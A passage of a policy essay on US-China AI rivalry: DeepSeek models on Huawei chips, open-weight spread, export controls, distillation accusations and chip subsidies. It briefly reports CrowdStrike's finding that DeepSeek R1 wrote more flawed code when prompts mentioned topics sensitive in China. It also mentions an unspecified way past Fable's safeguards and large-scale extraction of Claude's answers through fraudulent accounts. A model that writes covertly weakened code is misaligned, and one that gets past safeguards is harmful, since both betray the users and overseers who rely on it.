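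Dividing a model among more chips also makes it depend more on the links between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, calculates how fast those links must be. In the expert layers of V4-Pro, the larger model, the chips do 6,144 operations for every byte they exchange. A link of 1 GB/s can therefore keep up with about 6.1 trillion operations a second. For a chip that does 1,000 trillion:

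1,000 / 6.144 ≈ 163 GB/s

A faster link would not speed up the expert layers. With a link half as fast, moving the data would take twice as long as processing it, and those layers would run at half speed. The answers would stay the same, but the operator would need more chips to serve the same number of users.

Chinese links are sometimes faster than Nvidia's. Huawei's CloudMatrix384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs in one system. Engineers from Huawei and the Chinese cloud company SiliconFlow tested it and reported the results in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). With a model's experts spread across 256 devices, each device sent tokens out at 54 GB/s and collected results at 103 GB/s. Published figures for Nvidia's H800 on a conventional network were 39 and 40 GB/s.

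### Number formats

A 4-bit number can have only 16 values, so the weights in a small block share a scale, a multiplier that stretches those values to the right range. Chips differ in which formats they can calculate with directly. An operator can convert the weights to a format the chip supports, or keep the file as it is and unpack the numbers during the calculation.

DeepSeek's R1 model uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, which Huawei's Ascend 910C chip does not support, so SiliconFlow converted them to 8-bit integers. Zuo and colleagues then compared the converted model with DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks. The converted model scored higher on five and at most 0.73 percentage points lower on the rest. Differences this small could be ordinary variation between runs, though Huawei and SiliconFlow both had a commercial interest in a good result.

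Huang, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's Guangzhou campus, instead unpacked the 4-bit numbers to run V4-Flash on AMD's MI250, an American accelerator from 2021 with no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. In one version, his kernels looked up a whole number between −12 and 12 for each 4-bit code, multiplied it as an 8-bit integer, and then applied the scale.

An early version generated about 60 tokens a second, but its answers were wrong because one kernel returned zeros and another put blocks of results in the wrong order. The first correct version generated only about 15 tokens a second. By September 2026, with twice as many dies, Huang had reached 89 tokens a second for a single user and 1,327 in total for 64 users. Neither AMD nor DeepSeek had designed its product with the other in mind, so this is good evidence that a model can run on chips that lack its number format,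 though more slowly and with extra engineering work.

### Launch day on three companies' chips

V4 has a new attention mechanism, which needed new kernels on every chip. Shan, Quilici and Chen tested V4-Pro for SemiAnalysis from the day of its release and found that only Nvidia's and Huawei's software supported it properly at launch (*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, 2026). Only Nvidia's software had properly supported DeepSeek's previous generation at its launch.

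AMD's MI355X, a current American accelerator, generated one or two tokens a second for each user, much slower than people read. At first it couldn't use the 4-bit weights and needed an 8-bit copy. AMD's engineers replaced general-purpose code with kernels optimized for the chip, increasing throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days on the same hardware.

TensorRT-LLM, one of Nvidia's own engines, also failed. One of its kernels could handle only tables 4,096 numbers wide, while V4-Pro's are 7,168. Nvidia's engineers removed the error message without fixing the kernel, and for more than a week the program ran normally but produced invalid text.

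Huawei's success at launch took preparation. DeepSeek had tested its method of dividing experts among chips on both Nvidia and Ascend hardware, and Huawei had kernels ready. Shan and colleagues studied a timing record of an Ascend 950DT running V4-Flash and found the software well optimised. They had not yet published a comparison with Nvidia's chips under equal conditions.

Yu's experience is closer to an ordinary customer's. At the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, he ran two versions of V4-Flash on 16 Ascend 910 devices and had to make twelve changes to the vLLM plug-in for Ascend. One fault silently corrupted the model's output when the work was split in a particular way. Other faults crashed the service under load, so a separate program checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. One version worked best with about four streams of requests at a time,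 and its total output fell when it handled six.

Both versions eventually worked correctly. The one with image input matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks. Yu concluded that the main cost of using these chips is engineering effort rather than hardware. He tested a single server with software from before July 2026, and later software has probably fixed some of the faults.

### Measured speed

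The most detailed published comparison is still Zuo and colleagues' test of R1 on CloudMatrix384 in 2025. They measured the Ascend results themselves and took the Nvidia results from other developers.

| Accelerator | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 1,943 | Huawei and SiliconFlow |
| Nvidia H100 | 6,288 | 2,172 | SGLang's developers |
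| Nvidia H800, in daily service | 4,026 | 1,850 | DeepSeek |
| Nvidia H800, in a test | 7,839 | 2,325 | DeepSeek |

Each 910C therefore produced about 10 per cent fewer tokens a second than an H100. The comparison is only approximate, because the H100 was serving more users at a time and both results assume that the model correctly predicts an extra token 70 per cent of the time. The 910C's output fell to 538 tokens a second when each user had to receive a new token within 15 milliseconds.

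Zuo and colleagues emphasise output per unit of peak computing speed, on which the Ascend beat the H100. That result shows good software, but it doesn't measure what a customer would spend on chips and electricity. Nvidia already had better chips than the H100 by then, so the Ascend was further behind current American hardware than behind the H100.

The newest figures come from DeepSeek's own service. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the company runs V4.1 Flash on Ascend 950s for a substantial part of its traffic. Over two hours, requests averaged 98,000 input tokens, and the typical user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token, then received about 138 tokens a second. The wait was short largely because the system had already processed and stored most of the input. The figures don't include the number of chips, so they can't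 be used to calculate the cost of an answer, but they show a Chinese accelerator serving a large model quickly to paying customers.

Chip supply has been a bigger problem than compatibility. The South China Morning Post reports that DeepSeek warned that V4's throughput would be limited until the second half of 2026, when Huawei's new chips were due.

### Why training is harder to move

When a company runs a finished model, each request is largely independent. If a server fails, some users lose their answers and another server takes over. Training, by contrast, joins thousands of chips in one calculation. At each step, they process different text, combine the results and update the same weights before starting the next step. The slowest chip delays all the others, and a broken one can stop the run until engineers restore a saved copy.

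Large clusters fail often even when their chips are reliable. Suppose that each accelerator breaks down once in five years, or 43,800 hours. In a cluster of 6,000, the average time between failures is:

43,800 / 6,000 ≈ 7.3 hours

Training also needs far more memory. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, because it keeps a more precise copy of the weights and a record of recent changes to them. At that rate, a trillion parameters take up 16,000 GB, which would fill 250 accelerators with 64 GB each, not counting working memory.

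Small errors also matter more in training, where a slightly wrong number alters the weights and affects every later step. In a finished model, it may change one answer. Even chips that work correctly can give different results, because they round after each addition, which makes the result depend on the order of the additions. DeepSeek wrote kernels for V4 that always add in the same order, so if the model's error suddenly jumps, engineers can repeat the step exactly and look for the cause. A company that moves to a new chip has to build this reliability again.

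Finally, training needs kernels that running a model does not, because after each prediction the system works backwards through the layers to calculate how each weight should change. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, a Chinese research organisation, measured how immature kernels slowed further training of V4-Pro on Ascend 910Cs (*SLAI T-Rex*, 2026). The kernels for V4's attention mechanism took about a quarter of the computing time, most of which was spent moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle. Communication between chips took up 52 per cent of all device time.

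### What developers have trained on Ascend

Huawei has published the strongest evidence that a model can be trained from start to finish on Chinese chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a language model with 718 billion parameters that Huawei trained on about 6,000 of its Ascend chips. The model's necessary arithmetic used 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak, up from 18.9 per cent in Huawei's first attempt, on 4,000 chips. Huawei rates the model as comparable to DeepSeek's R1.

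The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, and V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token, compared with 39 billion for Pangu. If training time rises in proportion, Huawei's cluster would have needed:

33 trillion / 1.46 million × 49/39 ≈ 28 million seconds, or about 11 months

This is slow but possible, and a larger cluster or newer chips would make it faster. The estimate assumes utilisation would be the same on a model with a more complicated design.

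The Shenzhen institute raised V4-Pro's utilisation from 11.7 to 34.2 per cent by rewriting kernels and dividing the work differently. The extra training also raised the model's average score on planning and optimisation problems from 70 to 77 per cent. But this was post-training, which adjusts a finished model using far less data than the original training. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, cites the Shenzhen government's figure of 1,000 chips for what appears to be the same project. In November, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own answers.

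Zhipu, an AI company in Beijing, announced in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascend chips. GLM-Image is far smaller than leading language models. *SLAI T-Rex* lists Zhipu's large language model GLM-5 among projects closely tied to training systems like Nvidia's or Google's.

No one besides Huawei has shown in comparable detail that they trained a leading language model from scratch on Chinese chips. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at running models but struggling with training.

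DeepSeek may provide a better test. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, describes a plan to train DeepSeek's next model mainly on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) traces the report to unnamed industry sources in a Chinese financial newspaper. If V5 succeeds, the most useful details will be the number of chips, their utilisation and how often training stopped.

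### Whether models are becoming harder to move

Developers adapt models to particular chips, but can still end up with nearly the same design. Huawei simulated about 10,000 possible shapes for Pangu Ultra MoE and chose one that suited its Ascend chips, with 61 layers, a width of 7,680 and 256 experts. DeepSeek-V3, which was trained on Nvidia chips, has the same number of layers and experts and a width of 7,168.

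Number formats could diverge more. V4 uses a 4-bit format that several chipmakers share, but Nvidia also has its own, and *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (2026) covers another for Huawei's chips. An operator can unpack weights from any of these into a larger format, which reduces speed or uses more memory. Converting directly from one 4-bit format to another may reduce accuracy.

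More complicated models also need more new kernels. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. DeepSeek might then put less effort into code for Nvidia's chips. For now it supports both companies' chips, and the code it published in December for running its models on Ascend also works on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

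Running DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips has become easier since 2025, but with each new model design, chips without support prepared in advance have taken longer to catch up. Training code remains much more closely tied to its hardware, but this does not restrict where the finished weights can run. If DeepSeek trained V5 on Ascend and wrote no Nvidia kernels, other engineers could write them from the published weights and a description of the model. AMD's experience with V4-Pro suggests that this would take weeks.

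## Whether model weights stay on one side

A model trained on one side can run on the other side's chips once someone there has a copy of its weights. Open-weight models will probably spread this way, because copying a file costs almost nothing, developers cannot take back weights they have published, the law does little to stop publication, and companies on both sides already use the other's models. These reasons do not apply to the best American models, whose developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell only the models' answers.

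### Copying weights and trying to recall them

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 GB. On an office connection of 1 gigabit a second, downloading it takes:

500 × 8 / 1 = 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes

A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, which the sender still has. The weights are useless without chips, but a company that would need thousands of accelerators to train the model can run it on about nine. Serving millions of users takes far more, so a chip shortage limits how much a country can use a model even when everybody there has the weights.

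Model weights are hard to recall once they leak. In 2023, Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating.

A developer can still withhold its next model, and weights that have already been downloaded may be out of date within a year. Someone who builds on published weights needs the developer for upgrades, but not to keep a product running. Hygon was in the same position after AMD stopped sending it new processor designs.

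### Who uses Chinese open models

Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, commissioned a survey of 400 people who decide on AI spending at US companies. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chinese models accounted for 89 per cent of these companies' spending on open models.

| Model | Developer | Share of US companies' spending on open models |
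|---|---|---|
| Kimi | Moonshot AI (China) | 61% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek (China) | 15% |
| GLM | Zhipu, also called Z.ai (China) | 11% |
| Llama | Meta (US) | 7% |
| Qwen | Alibaba (China) | 3% |

Chinese developers dominate a small market. The survey puts open models' share at 19 per cent, up from 11 per cent a year earlier. Its growth rates for open and closed models imply that this is a share of tokens rather than money. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, so the share of spending is roughly:

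(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

The same companies raised the share of their AI spending going to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from 50 to 69 per cent. In August, Kulp (2026) found in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* that open models were still "far from the norm" in large companies, though more popular in highly regulated industries.

Spending is also a poor measure of use. A company that runs a published model on its own hardware pays nobody for the weights. Some of the money companies spend on Chinese models never reaches China, because anyone can host a published model. Cursor, an American programming tool, builds on a Chinese model and runs it on infrastructure from Fireworks, an American company.

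Download counts are flawed measures of use in different ways. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, found that Chinese developers had about 17 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with under 16 per cent for American developers. But a company can serve a million customers from a single download, while an automated test system may download the same file every day. Many people also download modified copies under other names.

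OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, can count actual use. Chinese open models averaged about 13 per cent of its tokens over the year to late 2025 and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. Its customers are mostly developers who like switching between models, so these figures probably overstate Chinese models' share elsewhere.

Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere, have used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). Airbnb's customer service agent runs on Qwen. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). AI Singapore, a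 state-funded programme, also built a version of its South-East Asian language model on Qwen in 2025, after using models from Meta and Google for earlier versions.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report with the House's China committee that the use of Chinese models in the US is already widespread but hard to track. A customer talking to an airline's or a shop's chatbot usually can't tell whose weights it runs on.

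### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, so this is also a fair measure of how far open models trail closed ones.

Reports since then describe a narrow gap. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story from July, says that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 comes close to leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The House Homeland Security Committee also says that Chinese open models perform near the frontier and that the US has no open model that competes on price and performance.

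Such comparisons can overstate the relative performance of the open models. They cover only models that people outside the laboratories can test, and in July Anthropic was still restricting Mythos, its cybersecurity model, to selected American organisations. A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on unfamiliar work.

How much seven months matters depends on the user. A retailer that wants a customer service agent can wait, but a team trying to find software flaws before attackers do has a strong reason to pay for the best model. If the team cannot buy access to that model, no published weights will replace it.

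### The US control of January 2025

The Biden administration tried to control weights directly in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies from the US and its close allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted published weights and the weights of closed models weaker than the best published one. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already leave out most published technology, and requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would have achieved little.

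The threshold was high. A common estimate for training is six operations per token for each parameter that the model uses. For DeepSeek's V4-Pro, that gives:

6 × 49 billion parameters × 33 trillion tokens ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about a tenth of the threshold. An American company could have trained the same model, kept the weights closed and sent them to China without falling under the rule.

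BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this removed the planned entry for weights on the US control list. Handing over closed weights probably still counts as releasing technology, so BIS could require a licence by letter, as it did for design software.

### Closed models and the order of June 2026

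Closed models are the main exception to the argument that weights cross between the two sides. OpenAI has blocked developers in mainland China from accessing its models since 2024. Anthropic's terms go further and, since September 2025, have excluded companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore can download Kimi and Llama, but it may not use Claude even as a service, let alone obtain its weights.

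The US government can close such a service quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm and covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

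Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to get past Fable's safeguards. It said the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. The order cited a rule on military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to foreigners from every country.

The order's legal basis is doubtful. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, BIS most likely relied on its deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Harvard Law Review questions whether using a model releases anything, because the user sees answers and never the weights, the structure or the source code. BIS had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that users can train a rival model on the answers. But the rule excludes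 object code, the form of a program that a machine runs, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why a model's answers should be treated differently. A company sued over the order on 23 June.

R Street, a Washington think tank that favours limited regulation, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The argument applies well to published weights but poorly to closed models, because the company that runs the servers can cut off a user as effectively as a Dutch factory can refuse to ship a chipmaking machine. Anthropic had disabled both models worldwide by midnight.

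### American proposals on Chinese models

US law generally does not stop an American company from downloading Chinese weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning imports of AI technology from China, but Congress did not pass his bill. The Trump administration has considered milder measures.

One option, which the Commerce Department examined in 2025, was to put Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List. The list restricts exports to the listed organisation, whereas downloading a model imports a file. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) therefore overstates the effect of a listing when it says this would effectively block American access to the laboratories' technology without a licence. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and its GLM models still had 11 per cent of US companies' open-model spending in September 2026. A listing does make customers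 nervous, and it could cause trouble for a company that sends technical data to the developer. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, as of October, Washington had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation.

Officials have also discussed making companies such as Airbnb state on their websites which Chinese models they use. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a way to discourage the use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear in November whether the idea had much support.

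The House committees want to go further. Their 12 recommendations include an American programme for open models and a component list for AI products that would show buyers which model is inside. The committees would also keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

A ban on commercial use of Chinese weights is probably the most effective option. Nobody can delete the copies already on American computers, but most large companies would obey because they have auditors, contracts and employees who might report them. The Commerce Department has powers over technology from foreign adversaries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. But those powers come from an emergency law that does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that published weights qualify.

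### Security risks and government bans

The House committees compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay billions to remove it. The comparison is only partly right, because a company can often switch models by changing its software, while a carrier has to send workers up masts to replace its equipment. If the company has trained the old model further on its own data, it will have to repeat that work on the new one and test the result.

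The risk of hidden behaviour is more serious. A model can write bad code or give slanted answers in circumstances that no test covered, even though a file of weights contains no program that could contact Beijing. The security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws more often when the request mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. This need not be deliberate, because training the model to avoid political subjects could have made it worse at other tasks.

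Government bans in force mostly cover Chinese companies' apps and online services. Australia, Taiwan and South Korea restricted DeepSeek on official devices in early 2025, and Italy's privacy regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. These decisions were largely about personal data going to servers in China, which does not happen when someone runs the weights on their own hardware. The Czech cybersecurity agency's 2025 warning against DeepSeek's products explicitly excluded open models that an organisation runs locally without contact with the company's servers.

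### Beijing's possible limits

A government has much more power over weights before they are published, while the developer has the only copies. Chinese authorities may use that power. In the month or so before July 2026, the Commerce Ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The Straits Times reports that the talks covered open models as well as closed ones. Officials also discussed making leaks or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law.

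It was unclear when or whether any limits would take effect, and two of the sources said they might apply only to future models. In May, a panel of Chinese legal experts had suggested how limits might work. Developers would only have to register basic open-source tools, while more advanced tools would need a security review. The most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

Such a system would keep Kimi K3's successors off American servers, though Kimi K3 itself would remain. China would also lose some of the work of foreign engineers, who find faults in published models and adapt them for new uses. The House Homeland Security Committee considers open publication a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent, and finds that China has begun trying to earn money from it. If so, Chinese developers might keep their best models closed for commercial reasons,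 even without being ordered to. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu already have closed models alongside their open ones.

### How distillation carries ability across

A developer can acquire some of a stronger closed model's ability without seeing its weights. It sends the model a large number of questions, keeps the useful answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. A Chinese developer can add an expensive answer from an American service to a training set and use it to train many later versions of its model.

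AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a version of Qwen. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

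Distillation does not reproduce the teacher. The student needs a capable base model, which takes large amounts of data and computing power to train. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be:

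16 million × 2,000 = 32 billion tokens

That is about a thousandth of the text on which DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, and three companies shared it, so it could not replace the original training. But a few thousand good examples can make a visible difference in the later stages, when a model learns to solve problems and use tools, as the Shanghai project hoped to show.

### The accusations of September 2026

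In April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, had already accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he argued that distillation lets foreign developers release models that only appear to match American ones, at a fraction of the cost.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies say Chinese developers had extracted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The developers allegedly sent requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, and saved money by sharing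 premium subscriptions among teams (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

China's Foreign Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were unfounded and that the country's AI came from its own efforts. The Commerce Ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, accused Washington of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

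The Commerce Ministry is right that distillation is common, and it isn't generally illegal. Prominent American developers also use Chinese open models in their products, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, but Chinese companies published those weights for others to use. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models. Chinese companies are accused of using fraudulent accounts to get those answers, and calling distillation neutral doesn't address that accusation.

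The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The published research supports the second view somewhat better, because DeepSeek and others have described design improvements that they could not have copied from a chatbot's answers. But developers have less reason to publish what they took from a competitor than what they invented themselves.

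American companies are trying to make distillation harder. In October, Anthropic stopped users from altering earlier parts of a conversation in ways that helped them extract Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou. If Chinese models fall further behind as these defences improve, that will support Washington's view, though new chip controls could also widen the gap.

### An American product on a Chinese model

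Harvey, a San Francisco company that sells AI to lawyers, built its first in-house model, Harvey Tenet, on Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chen (2026), in *Harvey's Kimi K3 move signals growing traction among US businesses*, reported in August that Harvey trained K3 further and described the results on complex legal tasks as state of the art. That is Harvey's own assessment, and Chen writes for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Harvey's choice still suggests that K3 is capable, since the company is unlikely to have built a product for cautious customers on a weak model.

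Tenet would keep working if Moonshot closed or if Beijing banned exports of new models, although a ban would force Harvey to stay with K3 or move its legal training to another base model. An American rule could do more damage. Under the House committees' proposals, for example, a law firm working on a federal contract might have to use a different model, and a list of components would show its clients that Tenet came from a Chinese model.

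### A Chinese model trained in Malaysia

In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held at least 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to use them to train a model and take it home. A trillion-parameter model, at 500 GB, would take up less than a hundredth as much space as the data.

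The chips never entered China, and renting them was generally legal. Under the rule of November 2026, the data centre would probably need a US licence. If each server had eight H200s, their combined TPP, the measure of performance that BIS uses, would be:

300 × 8 × 15,800 ≈ 38 million

The threshold is 12 million, but the licence covers the chips, not the model. The old control on weights would not have applied either, because at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed the H200s would need more than three years to reach its cutoff of 10²⁶ operations. A US licence requirement can therefore stop the company's next training run in Malaysia, but the weights from the first run can still be used on Huawei's chips in China.

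## Whether export controls slow or speed Chinese chipmaking

American export controls have left Chinese companies short of advanced chips and given them a stronger incentive to make their own. Supporters of the controls care most about the shortage, while critics care most about the incentive.

### The argument for denying China chips

McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, takes a similar view in *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, as does David Feith, a former Trump administration official, in a statement that the Hudson Institute published. Their case rests on five premises:

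1. Computing power will do much to decide which country leads in AI, and AI will matter greatly for military strength.
2. The next few years matter most.
3. Chinese companies cannot make enough good chips in those years without foreign help.
4. The United States and its allies can keep most of the missing chips and machines out of China.
5. Beijing will try to replace foreign suppliers whatever Washington does, so selling to China would not slow it much.

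The debate is urgent largely because of recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats this as the central issue. If AI speeds up research on its successors, a lead of a year or two over Chinese laboratories could grow. Otherwise, those laboratories could catch up later with better chips, and delaying them would have achieved little.

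Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. McGuire disputes this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. TrendForce's *U.S. Council* reports that McGuire projects Nvidia's lead over Huawei will reach 17 times by the second half of 2027.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the case for export controls. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), supports the controls but concludes that they can at best slow Chinese efforts, and only if the US prevents large-scale smuggling and stops Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC.

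Denying China advanced chips has support in both American parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, wanted any route for advanced chips to China "slammed shut". The committee's leading Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of raising profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

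### The argument for selling

In May 2025 Huang called the chip controls a failure and said they had given Chinese companies more energy and government support. ITIF (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, and R Street make much the same argument:

1. Chinese customers who cannot buy American products will buy Chinese ones.
2. Those sales give Chinese suppliers money and experience, so they improve faster than they would have otherwise.
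3. American firms lose revenue that would have paid for research, and the US market alone is too small to replace it.
4. If Washington allowed sales, Chinese customers would keep buying American products, and the United States would keep its lead and its influence.

Huang was more cautious at the December hearing. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* reports that he had once said he was certain nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but two days before the hearing he told House members that he did not know or recall the answers to many of their questions. That makes him a poor witness on smuggling,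 but it doesn't refute the economic argument.

The claim that China would keep buying is harder to defend, because Beijing held back H200 imports after Washington approved them. Heritage also notes that some advocates of sales say Chinese chips already match American ones. If so, customers would have little reason to stay with Nvidia, and sales would preserve little American influence.

### Chips and machines

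Both sides can be right, because export controls could slow Chinese chipmaking at first and speed it up later. An AFP story in Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026), cites experts who said that tighter restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term but give Beijing more reason to develop its own. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reaches a similar conclusion. The controls' effects on China's current output, its later capability and American firms' income are therefore separate questions.

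The answers also depend on whether Washington restricts chips or the machines used to make them. When Nvidia sells an accelerator to Alibaba, China gains computing power and Huawei loses a possible sale. When Applied Materials sells a deposition machine to SMIC, Naura loses a possible sale, but SMIC can make more chips for Huawei.

If Washington blocks sales of both chips and chipmaking machines to China, Huawei has eager customers but fewer chips to sell them. Its guaranteed market is worth less if it cannot fill its orders, although scarcity lets it charge more. Washington could instead allow chip sales and withhold the machines. That would take customers from Huawei without helping SMIC, but it would give China more computing power during the years that supporters of blocking chip sales consider most important.

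### What changed after 2022

China was trying to replace foreign chipmaking machines long before the broad export controls of October 2022. Gregory Allen's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, published by CSIS, traces the effort to a 2006 science plan. A 2015 roadmap called for Chinese-made immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the controls.

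But purchases of Chinese machines rose sharply only after those controls. Allen estimates that Chinese firms supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China in 2023, though the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15 per cent. R Street gives 25 per cent for 2024 and 35 per cent for 2025. The estimates use different methods, so the size of the jump in 2024 is uncertain.

Stockpiling may explain why the increase came so late. Chinese factories rushed to buy foreign machines while they could, and in mid-2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, said their customers were still struggling to absorb the machines. But the delay also left time for other causes, including new subsidies, to contribute to the increase. Some of those subsidies were a response to the controls. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* reports that China's third state chip fund gave priority to equipment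 after Washington tightened its rules.

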